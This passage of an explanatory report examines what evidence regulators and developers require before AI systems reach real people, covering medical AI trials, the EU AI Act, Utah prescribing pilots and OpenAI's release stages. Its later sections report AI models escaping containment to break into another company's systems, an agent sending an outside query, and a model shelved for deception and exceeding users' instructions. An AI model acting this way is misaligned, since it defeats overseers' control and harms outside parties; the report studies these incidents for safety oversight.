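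At its least cautious setting, the AI could have avoided the rapid laboratory test, which uses up tissue, for 43% of samples. Negative results from the AI and rapid test combined were correct 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone in earlier records. But the trial had so few samples that the true figure for the combined process could plausibly have been as low as 93%. The trial therefore could not rule out that the AI would cause a few more patients to miss the right drug.

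### What happens when doctors see the output

A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the AI. Clinicians may ignore correct warnings or accept wrong ones, and either can make a good model useless or dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore recommends following the silent trial with a small study, in which clinicians use the system under close observation, and then a randomised trial. The small study should record how easy the system is to use, how often clinicians overrule it, and whether they trust it too much. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for such studies.

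After their silent trial, Gallifant and colleagues ran a small randomised study of this kind, although it didn't involve treatment decisions. Seventeen research staff labelled side effects in 20 notes, half of them with the AI's suggestions. The AI reduced the median time per note from about seven minutes to four. The staff got all six current severity grades right for 26% of notes with the AI and 19% without it.

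Agreement among the staff rose far more than their accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement on severity rose from 0.22 to 0.85 for one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for the other. The share of individual severity grades that were correct rose only from 80% to 84%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The staff may have been copying the AI, including its mistakes. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say their study couldn't distinguish it from a real gain in consistency. A hospital would want to know which it was before relying on staff to catch the AI's errors.

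### Asking for more evidence as more people use a tool

Hospitals also set their own requirements. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a language-model system that Duke University's health system built to search and summarise patients' records. Scout links every claim in its answers to the source note or test result, and it doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment.

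Duke gave Scout to trial participants in seven specialties and a limited group of other staff in September 2025, then to 8,306 accounts in July 2026. In the randomised trial, Scout cut the time staff needed for a task by 38%, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Reviewers also checked 187 of its claims by hand and found no invented content. By the rule of three, Scout could still be inventing up to 1.6% of its claims. Staff gave Scout about 80,000 tasks in 11 months, so even at one claim per task, a rate just under that limit would mean well over 1,000 invented claims.

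Staff can save an instruction, such as one for writing a discharge summary, and share it with colleagues. A badly written instruction can then cause the same mistake in many patients' records, so Duke asks for more evidence as the number of users grows.

| Users of the saved instruction | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patients |
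| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 test runs, also checked for safety, with training material and a central review |
| Everyone with a use for it | Formal approval, then continuing automated checks for errors, with major findings reported to the hospital's oversight body |

This division of work seems sensible because a doctor who writes an instruction for personal use can usually spot its mistakes, while a colleague who finds it in a shared library knows less about its weaknesses. Most instructions also never spread far. Staff used 752 saved instructions during the study, and only two completed the final approval.

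However, the early thresholds are statistically weak. With five patients, a success rate above 85% requires success on all five, and an instruction that fails a quarter of the time would still have a 24% chance of passing. Thirty runs without a failure would still leave a failure rate of up to about 10% plausible, and Duke doesn't say that all 30 must succeed. These thresholds are tolerable only because a clinician is supposed to check each output.

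Some errors are hard for that clinician to see. While evaluating an instruction for discharge summaries in April 2026, Duke's reviewers noticed that Scout sometimes misread drug doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only someone who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. The team told Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first in that instruction and later for all users. No incorrect summary had entered a patient's record. In May, testing revealed a rare fault that could have let Scout answer without supporting evidence, and the team added automatic tests for it that run before every update.

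Those discoveries support the staged approach better than the specific thresholds do. Yeh and colleagues call the thresholds pragmatic and say nobody has independently validated them. Their study also lacks the complete record of incidents needed to tell whether instructions that passed a stage caused fewer errors than those that hadn't.

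## What do AI laws and regulatory sandboxes require before a real-world trial?

The EU AI Act lets a company test a high-risk AI system on members of the public once a national authority has approved its plan. The Act doesn't require any particular test result first. Utah considers test results as well as plans before it lets an AI renew or issue prescriptions, but its first pilot relied on results from a different task.

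### The conditions in Article 60

*Article 60* of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that shortlists job applicants, marks exams or scores people for credit. A 2026 amendment extended it to AI in some regulated products, including medical devices, but those products must still follow their own trial rules.

The company first writes a testing plan and submits it to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where it wants to test. The plan describes the test's objectives and methods, where it will take place, whom it will involve, how long it will last, and how the company will monitor it.

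Under Article 60, a test counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, except in countries whose law doesn't recognise approval by silence. An overworked authority could therefore let a test start without anyone having read the plan, which doesn't have to contain any results. The FDA has the same time limit for drug trials, but a drug company has to send it animal and manufacturing data.

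The company must also register the test in an EU database. Only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to publish it, so outside researchers can't easily find out how many tests are under way or how they ended.

A test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months without a second approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Article 60 doesn't limit the number of people involved, so a test of recruitment software could cover 50 applicants or 50,000. The company doesn't have to start with the smaller number, though the authority could insist on that before approving the plan.

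People who take part in the test must give informed consent. Under Article 61, the company has to tell them the purpose of the test, how long it will last, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete their data afterwards.

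Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. Suppose an employer tests software that rejects job applications. If a recruiter rereads the rejected applications before anyone is hired, a mistake does the applicant very little harm. If the employer fills the job first, nobody can properly undo the mistake. Like the FAA's energy limits for light drones, this condition limits the harm a bad system can do, even if the company has badly overestimated its system.

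During the test, qualified people must oversee the system, and the authority can inspect without warning. The company must report any serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. It must then fix the problem immediately. If it doesn't, it must suspend the test until the problem is fixed, or end the test. The company is also liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

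None of these conditions sets a minimum amount of testing before the trial. An authority can ask for test results and refuse a plan that has none, but two authorities could reasonably ask for very different amounts of evidence. This may be acceptable for recruitment software, because consent and reversible decisions protect applicants even if the software is poor. The same conditions would protect a pedestrian much less from a self-driving car.

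### Vehicles, trains and aircraft

The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act added *Article 60a*, which lets each member state decide whether to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in products that have their own European safety laws, such as vehicles, trains and aircraft. A state that permits these tests must adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission before using it.

The company and the authority have to agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. Most of Article 60's other conditions also apply, including the time limits, consent, oversight, and the duty to report incidents and stop, but outcomes don't have to be reversible. This omission is understandable because nobody can reverse a collision, but it removes the condition that best protects people from a system with little supporting evidence.

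Consent also protects people less here, because the requirement covers a car's passengers but probably not a cyclist the car overtakes. Article 60a requires a high level of protection for health and safety. A country could meet that standard by requiring a minimum mileage or a safety case, but the Act doesn't require either.

Article 60 has applied since August 2026, but Article 60a has little practical effect in a country until that country adopts a framework. The amendment also postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, the Act generally doesn't stop a company from selling a system that doesn't meet the requirements, so the company has less reason to apply for a test.

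### Testing inside a sandbox

A company can also test its system in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator supervises and advises the company while it develops or tests a product. Under the EU AI Act, the company and the regulator agree on a sandbox plan, and they must also agree on specific safeguards before any real-world test in the sandbox. The regulator can then relax Article 60's time limit and its special protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

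A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined under the Act, though it remains liable for damage. At the end it receives a report on what it did and learned, which it can use when it seeks approval to sell the system.

Closer supervision can reasonably replace some prior evidence, since an official who sees results every week can stop a bad test early. This only works if the authority has staff who understand the system. Supervision also works better for problems that appear quickly than for rare ones, which may not occur during the test.

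### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah's sandbox, the state agrees not to enforce particular rules against a company for a limited period, usually a year, if the company keeps to an agreed plan. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a healthcare company submits a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside clinical and technical experts review. The company also provides a demonstration, preferably a version that officials can try to break, and a list of its own test cases if the product uses generative AI. The office generally accepts concrete commitments to add safeguards later, so a company can enter the sandbox before all its safeguards are built.

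Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, began the first prescribing pilot in January 2026. Its AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, and refers complicated cases to a doctor.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the prior evidence. Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors.

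*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports a state spokesperson's claim that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. If this was the same study, it didn't test renewals. In urgent care, a doctor works out what is wrong with someone who has a new complaint. For a renewal, the main question is whether a drug the patient already takes is still safe and effective, and the answer may depend on a recent blood test or a gradual change in kidney function. Good results in urgent care are encouraging, but they don't show how often the AI would renew a drug that should be stopped.

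For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to review every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would review each renewal afterwards, and then doctors would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The table applies the rule of three to these stages and to those of a later Nolla Health pilot, which issues new prescriptions for acne.

| Pilot | Patients treated without a serious error | Rate of serious errors that is still possible |
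|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, end of first stage | 250 | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, end of second stage | 1,250 | 0.24% |
| Nolla Health, end of first stage | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla Health, end of second stage | 500 | 0.6% |

Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients in Utah could use the system in its first year. If 20,000 did, an error rate of 0.24% would mean 48 serious errors. Doctors checking 5–10% of renewals would find only two to five of these errors, assuming they recognised every error they saw.

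The calculation also treats all renewals as alike. Spread evenly, 250 renewals would be little more than one per drug on the list. In practice, common drugs would make up most renewals, so the AI could have completed the first stage after renewing many blood pressure pills and hardly any blood thinners. The state later changed this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, Doctronic needs 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, instead of 250, before every drug can advance. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

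In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because the pilot was still in its first stage and a doctor was approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop immediately, but the board was also worried about the later stages, when the AI would act without prior approval. The state now presents new proposals to a working group of the board before approving them.

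### What agreement with a doctor can show

Doctronic's pilot measures how often a doctor agrees with the AI, but a high agreement rate can hide dangerous errors. If 95% of renewal requests should be approved, an AI that approved every request would agree with a perfect doctor 95% of the time and still miss every dangerous case. Doctronic therefore has to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately. The state also says it analyses each disagreement for risk, which is more informative than the overall percentage.

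The doctor and the AI can also agree because both lack the same information. A pharmacy critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the AI can't measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. A doctor reviewing the request remotely can't measure it either. To find out whether renewals went well, someone would have to follow the patients and compare them with similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions as usual.

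### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot began in October 2026. Its app examines photographs of a patient's face, takes a medical history, and chooses a treatment from an approved list of creams and other skin products. It treats only adults with mild to moderate acne and doesn't prescribe pills.

Before the pilot, Nolla reported that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). This evidence is closer to the task than Doctronic's. Its strength depends on the number of cases. With 50 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 88%, but with 5,000 it would be unlikely to be below 95.5%. It also matters whether the clinicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, since people tend to accept a reasonable suggestion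 they have already seen.

At 96% agreement, a clinician would have chosen differently for about 20 of the first 500 patients. Many of these differences may be harmless, because two dermatologists can prefer different creams. Utah expects companies in its sandbox to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often human reviewers disagree with each other. That comparison would make an agreement rate like Nolla's much easier to interpret.

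*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. A serious error rate of up to 3% would still be possible if there were no serious errors among the first 100 patients, and up to 0.6% if there were none among the first 500. If 10,000 people then used the app, those rates would mean 300 and 60 serious errors.

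These limits are tolerable for most of what can go wrong with an acne cream. The usual harm is sore or peeling skin, which gets better when the patient stops using the cream. The short list of treatments protects patients more than the 100 reviewed prescriptions do, because it rules out the most dangerous mistakes in advance. The same numbers would be far too weak for isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

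Even with creams, the app could make serious errors, such as treating a skin cancer as a spot or recommending a cream that is unsuitable during pregnancy. If it made such an error once in 1,000 patients, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. Reviewing a few hundred prescriptions can therefore show whether the app often chooses badly, but to assess rare dangers Nolla needs other evidence, such as tests on many photographs of conditions that resemble acne.

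The length of follow-up matters as well as the number of patients. Acne treatments often take weeks to work, and an allergic reaction can take days to appear. If 100 people signed up in the first week, doctors could finish reviewing their prescriptions before anyone knew how the patients had fared. A minimum follow-up period would solve this with little added burden.

Nolla's patients also pay for the service, from $4.99 a month, whereas California bans fares in self-driving tests. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) does prevent Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm, but it can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission first.

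Some doctors would set a higher standard before any AI prescribes. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts argue that such systems should meet requirements comparable to a doctor's years of education, examinations and supervised practice. Their argument seems excessive for an app that can only choose among a few creams, but more persuasive for Doctronic's list, which includes blood thinners, antidepressants and drugs for heart failure.

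### AI Live Testing in British finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, runs a scheme called AI Live Testing. The main entry criterion is that a firm must be past the proof-of-concept stage and have a system that it is ready to use in UK financial markets. The FCA also expects the firm to have thought through how it will test the system and manage the risks to customers. Firms at an earlier stage can use the separate Supercharged Sandbox, which gives them computing power and data for experiments.

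During live testing, FCA staff and technical specialists discuss with the firm how to evaluate and monitor its system. The firm must still follow existing rules on treating customers fairly. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

The criterion requires a firm to do some testing before it applies, but the FCA sets no pass mark. If a bank applied with a chatbot tested on thousands of invented questions about savings accounts, the FCA would have to judge whether that was enough. Uncertain evidence is easier to accept in finance because a firm can often compensate a customer for a mistake. Compensation helps less if someone lost a home because a system wrongly refused to reschedule a debt.

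### Plans and results

Article 60 relies on plans, which let a regulator see in advance who will monitor the system and what will make them stop it. A small company can write a plan before it has access to thousands of patients or customers. But a company can also write an excellent plan for a bad system. Article 60's protections are strongest where people can undo the system's decisions.

Results can reveal a bad system before it affects anyone, but only if they come from the same task and similar people. Doctronic's results did not meet this condition. Requiring results can also favour companies that already have many users, unless the regulator accepts silent trials or other tests that don't affect the public.

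The two work best together when the plan states in advance which results will allow the trial to expand. Utah's office says that a pilot ordinarily has to reach a numerical rate of agreement with clinicians before their review becomes lighter, and that a pilot that misses a benchmark doesn't advance. Doctronic's original agreement lists this rate as a benchmark but doesn't give a number. Patients and doctors who read it could learn how many prescriptions a doctor would check, but not how many disagreements would keep those checks in place.

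## What must a general-purpose AI model show before the public may use it?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tests its models before release against standards it wrote itself. Since June 2026, the US government has also influenced when some models reach the public, using criteria it hasn't published. Neither OpenAI nor the government relies on a measure comparable to California's 50,000 test miles.

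### Why a conversation isn't like a test mile

Conversations with a general-purpose model vary more than miles of city driving, where one mile is a fairly good guide to the next. The model may write a birthday poem for one user, debug a bank's software for another and answer a third who is thinking about suicide, so a million conversations without a serious failure might include very few where a mistake could do serious harm. When the model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser to carry out a task, it isn't clear what to count, because a single instruction can lead to thousands of actions over several hours.

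Some users also try to make the model fail. Pedestrians rarely do this to a self-driving car, but a hacker may spend days looking for a wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards and then post it online for thousands of people to copy. The rule of three assumes that failures occur independently and at a steady rate, which isn't true here. A record of malfunctions would also leave out some of the worst harm, which would come from a model working well, for instance by giving a terrorist correct instructions for growing a pathogen.

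Even if conversations could be counted like test miles, a million realistic conversations without a serious failure would still be consistent with a true rate of about three per million. At that rate, a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about 300 serious failures a day. Its first day would also involve a hundred times as much use as all the testing before it, and Bishop and colleagues calculate that a clean record adds almost no confidence when use expands that much.

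A developer can reduce this problem by giving a model to a few users first. That doesn't work if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), because anyone can then copy the model and the developer can't recall it.

Developers also release new versions quickly. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two related models in September 2026, and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. At that pace, several newer versions would replace a model before a year-long trial of it ended.

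### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers therefore test for what a model could do in the wrong hands or outside human control. Twelve companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks since an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The elements that such policies share, as listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, include timetables for testing and commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the company has safeguards for it. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

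OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers risks such as a model contributing to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It sorts models into three tiers for each of several dangers. The table paraphrases the top two tiers.

| Danger | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps small groups attack on a much larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
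| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Does long, complex tasks about as well as an expert, and can reliably evade many methods of detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control |

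OpenAI is still working out how to assess a fourth danger, the manipulation of public opinion. It thinks monitoring after release may address this better than tests beforehand.

Before deployment, OpenAI tests whether a model might have reached a new threshold, using scores it set in advance. A low score is reassuring, but it may only mean that the testers didn't get the best out of the model, and a user with better tools might get more. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of testing as the minimum the model can do. When it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a new threshold, it has sometimes assumed that the model had. A high score isn't conclusive either, and leads to further tests, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

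OpenAI may still release a model that reaches a higher tier, but not if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under a separate internal framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that such a model needed stronger safeguards, and released Astra later that month.

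The decision to release Astra therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked. Safeguards are harder to test than the ability because attackers adapt, and a filter that blocked every attack the testers tried may miss one invented later.

The tiers also leave a lot to judgement. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon, and OpenAI calls its process for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold "holistic". The California DMV's "unreasonable risk" standard is just as vague, but a public official applies it, whereas the developer of an AI model applies the tiers itself.

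### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI gives a model to its own staff before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

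During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model on computers cut off from the internet. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment (the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. It monitors everything the most advanced models produce, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order.

Before staff can use the model for ordinary work, it is tested for alignment and for how easy it is to monitor. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, for example, is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Some alignment tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of programming tasks that staff gave to earlier models, to see how the new one would behave. These replays are realistic and harm nobody, but they cover only programming situations that staff have already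 met.

Internal deployment is a small trial with considerable risks, because the model can now reach the internet, the staff's messages and OpenAI's source code. OpenAI monitors this use too, and for its most capable models it reviews the resulting warnings before public release. It also runs more safety tests, attacks the safeguards with automated tools and publishes the results. Outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four groups that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

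Staff use can reveal a lot about how an agent behaves when it has access to valuable code. It reveals much less about how a chatbot responds to a lonely teenager or what a criminal could get from it, because OpenAI's employees are a poor sample of the public. A small release to outside users would provide some of the missing evidence.

The three stages also assume that a model can't affect anyone outside the company during research. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, OpenAI was collecting the kind of evidence that a regulator might ask for.

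OpenAI rebuilt its research systems, but on 20 September an agent in training found another way out of them and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

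OpenAI now argues for evidence at an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

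A safety case for training may be easier to write than one for release. The training case has to show that the model can't escape containment and that someone would notice and stop it if it did. Engineers can check this by trying to break the barriers, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models do so continually. No comparable test could show that a chatbot won't harm any of its users.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

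On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model fell short because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

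These faults were particularly serious because, according to Gangwar, this model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. A user may notice if a chatbot misreports one answer, but if an agent works alone for hours, exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did, the user may find out only after something has gone wrong.

The cancellation is good evidence that internal results can stop a release, even one planned for the following month, but weaker evidence that the standard is high enough. Unless OpenAI publishes the score it required and the score the model achieved, nobody outside the company can tell how far short the model fell, or whether earlier models only just passed.

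A company can also change its own standard. The month before the cancellation, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but OpenAI still writes them, applies them and loses money when a model fails them.

### What governments require now

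OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the document records how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it is the public summary of a longer safety framework. OpenAI also has procedures for reporting critical safety incidents to the authorities.

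OpenAI describes these mainly as duties to assess risks, write down how it manages them and report what goes wrong. They help outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. But OpenAI chose the tiers in the framework, and a company that set itself a lower standard could document it just as thoroughly.

The federal government has gone further without a new law. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release and stated that it didn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the public lost access to both. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that other developers could no longer treat the review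 as voluntary.

OpenAI's next launch supports that argument. The company had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The 12-day preview was a sensible way to test GPT-5.6, because a few known organisations used it while a mistake could affect only a limited number of people. But the government hasn't published its review framework, so nobody outside knows what result would have kept the model in preview. The next developer therefore can't prepare for review, and the public can't check that officials apply the same standard to every company.

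The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, accepts that the action against one of Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It objects to a president holding this power in secret, because an administration could use it to favour a friendly company or punish a critic. A group of senators made a milder request for a "rigorous, predictable" process set out in law (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

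### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add before release | Who would do the testing | Status |
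|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The company would need approval to release an advanced model | Independent organisations | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan |
| SAFE AI Act | The model would have to meet government standards, with tests before staff or public use | Government evaluators working inside the company | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

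Each proposal has to define which models it covers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company knows how much computation it used before it tests the model, so officials can apply the rule early. But computation doesn't measure what a model can do, and developers who learn to train more efficiently could build a dangerous model below the threshold.

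The regulator would also need enough staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post about the earlier version, lists some of the work, including licensing the independent testers, reviewing confidential incident reports and deciding what counts as a "substantial modification" to a model. That last decision would determine when an updated model needed a new evaluation.

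The SAFE AI Act would do the most to limit how companies develop models. It would let the government require companies to limit how fast a model's abilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which might encourage careful testing even where the government's standards had gaps.

Its main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than three months after previewing GPT-5.6, so companies could release several generations of models before the tests became compulsory.

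A federal law could also make it harder to stop a release. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might leave the government with less legal power to block a dangerous model than it has today.

### Should models need approval, as drugs do?

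The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to drug regulation because a company would have to convince a regulator before selling its product. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, said that developers should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for binding standards and independent evaluations because they don't trust AI companies to set their own rules.

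The record of drug trials supports them. Only about 8% of drugs that enter trials win approval, and companies would have much less reason to pay for the trials that rule out many of the others if they didn't have to convince a regulator.

Drug approval works partly because the question is narrow. The company names a disease, a dose and a group of patients, and the FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks for those patients. A chatbot's uses are not limited in this way, and no regulator could assess them all. An AI regulator could instead examine only a few severe dangers, such as those in OpenAI's tiers, and leave medical or financial uses to the authorities that already oversee them. This seems workable, although people might think the approval covers more than it does, since a model that passed a review for weapons risk could still give terrible medical advice.

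A harder problem is that nobody can run the equivalent of a phase 3 trial for the worst dangers. Researchers can give a drug to thousands of patients and record what happens, but they can't ask thousands of volunteers to try to make a pathogen. Testers have to use substitutes, such as exam questions about laboratory work or harmless tasks that need similar skills. Monkeys were a misleading substitute for people in tests of the drug TGN1412, and a test of whether a model helps people make weapons could also mislead if it left out the step where amateurs usually fail.

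This weakens the comparison with final drug approval, but there is still a case for a regulator. The FDA also uses indirect evidence to decide whether a first human trial can begin, and it can limit the damage from a mistake by keeping the trial small. An AI regulator could similarly approve a limited preview first and a general release later. It would still struggle with rare misuse, because the first few hundred trusted partners in a preview are unlikely to include a terrorist.

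Updates would also complicate review, because an AI developer may change a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools, while a drug company normally sells the same molecule for years. As with self-driving cars, a full review of every update would delay fixes. The regulator could let companies rerun a fixed set of tests after small updates and require a full review when a model gains new abilities or tools, but it would have to define clearly which updates need a full review. California dropped a similar requirement for self-driving cars partly because companies found the wording unclear.

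An approval system also gives officials more power over companies, so the objections to the secret federal review would apply to a badly written licensing law. Published standards, written reasons for decisions and a right to appeal in court would help. A deadline would protect companies from endless delay. The EU treats a regulator's silence as approval for some trials, but a licensing law shouldn't do that when the possible harm includes mass deaths.

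The most serious weakness of approval at release is that a model can cause harm before it is released, as the July break-in showed. An experimental drug stays in the laboratory until someone gives it to a patient, but OpenAI's models reached another company's computers by themselves. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule about releases wouldn't have applied to it. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before staff use a model, but the break-in happened during a test. To prevent another break-in, a regulator would need evidence that the barriers containing a model work before anyone tests its hacking skills.

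## Can simulation, internal tests or experience elsewhere replace local operation?

A developer that wants to test a car in a new city usually has plenty of evidence already, but most of it comes from simulators, other cities or earlier versions of the software. This evidence can replace part of the local driving if the developer shows that the same results would hold for the car running its current software on the new city's streets.

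### Checking a simulator against reality

Engineers check a simulator by repeating its tests in the real world. They can start with the parts, for example by giving a real car and its simulated copy the same throttle and steering commands and comparing how far each travels and how tightly it turns. Then they run whole scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, in the simulator and with a dummy on a test track. They compare the car's path and whether it stopped in time. They need new measurements for this, because a simulator tuned to match one set of track tests will match those tests.

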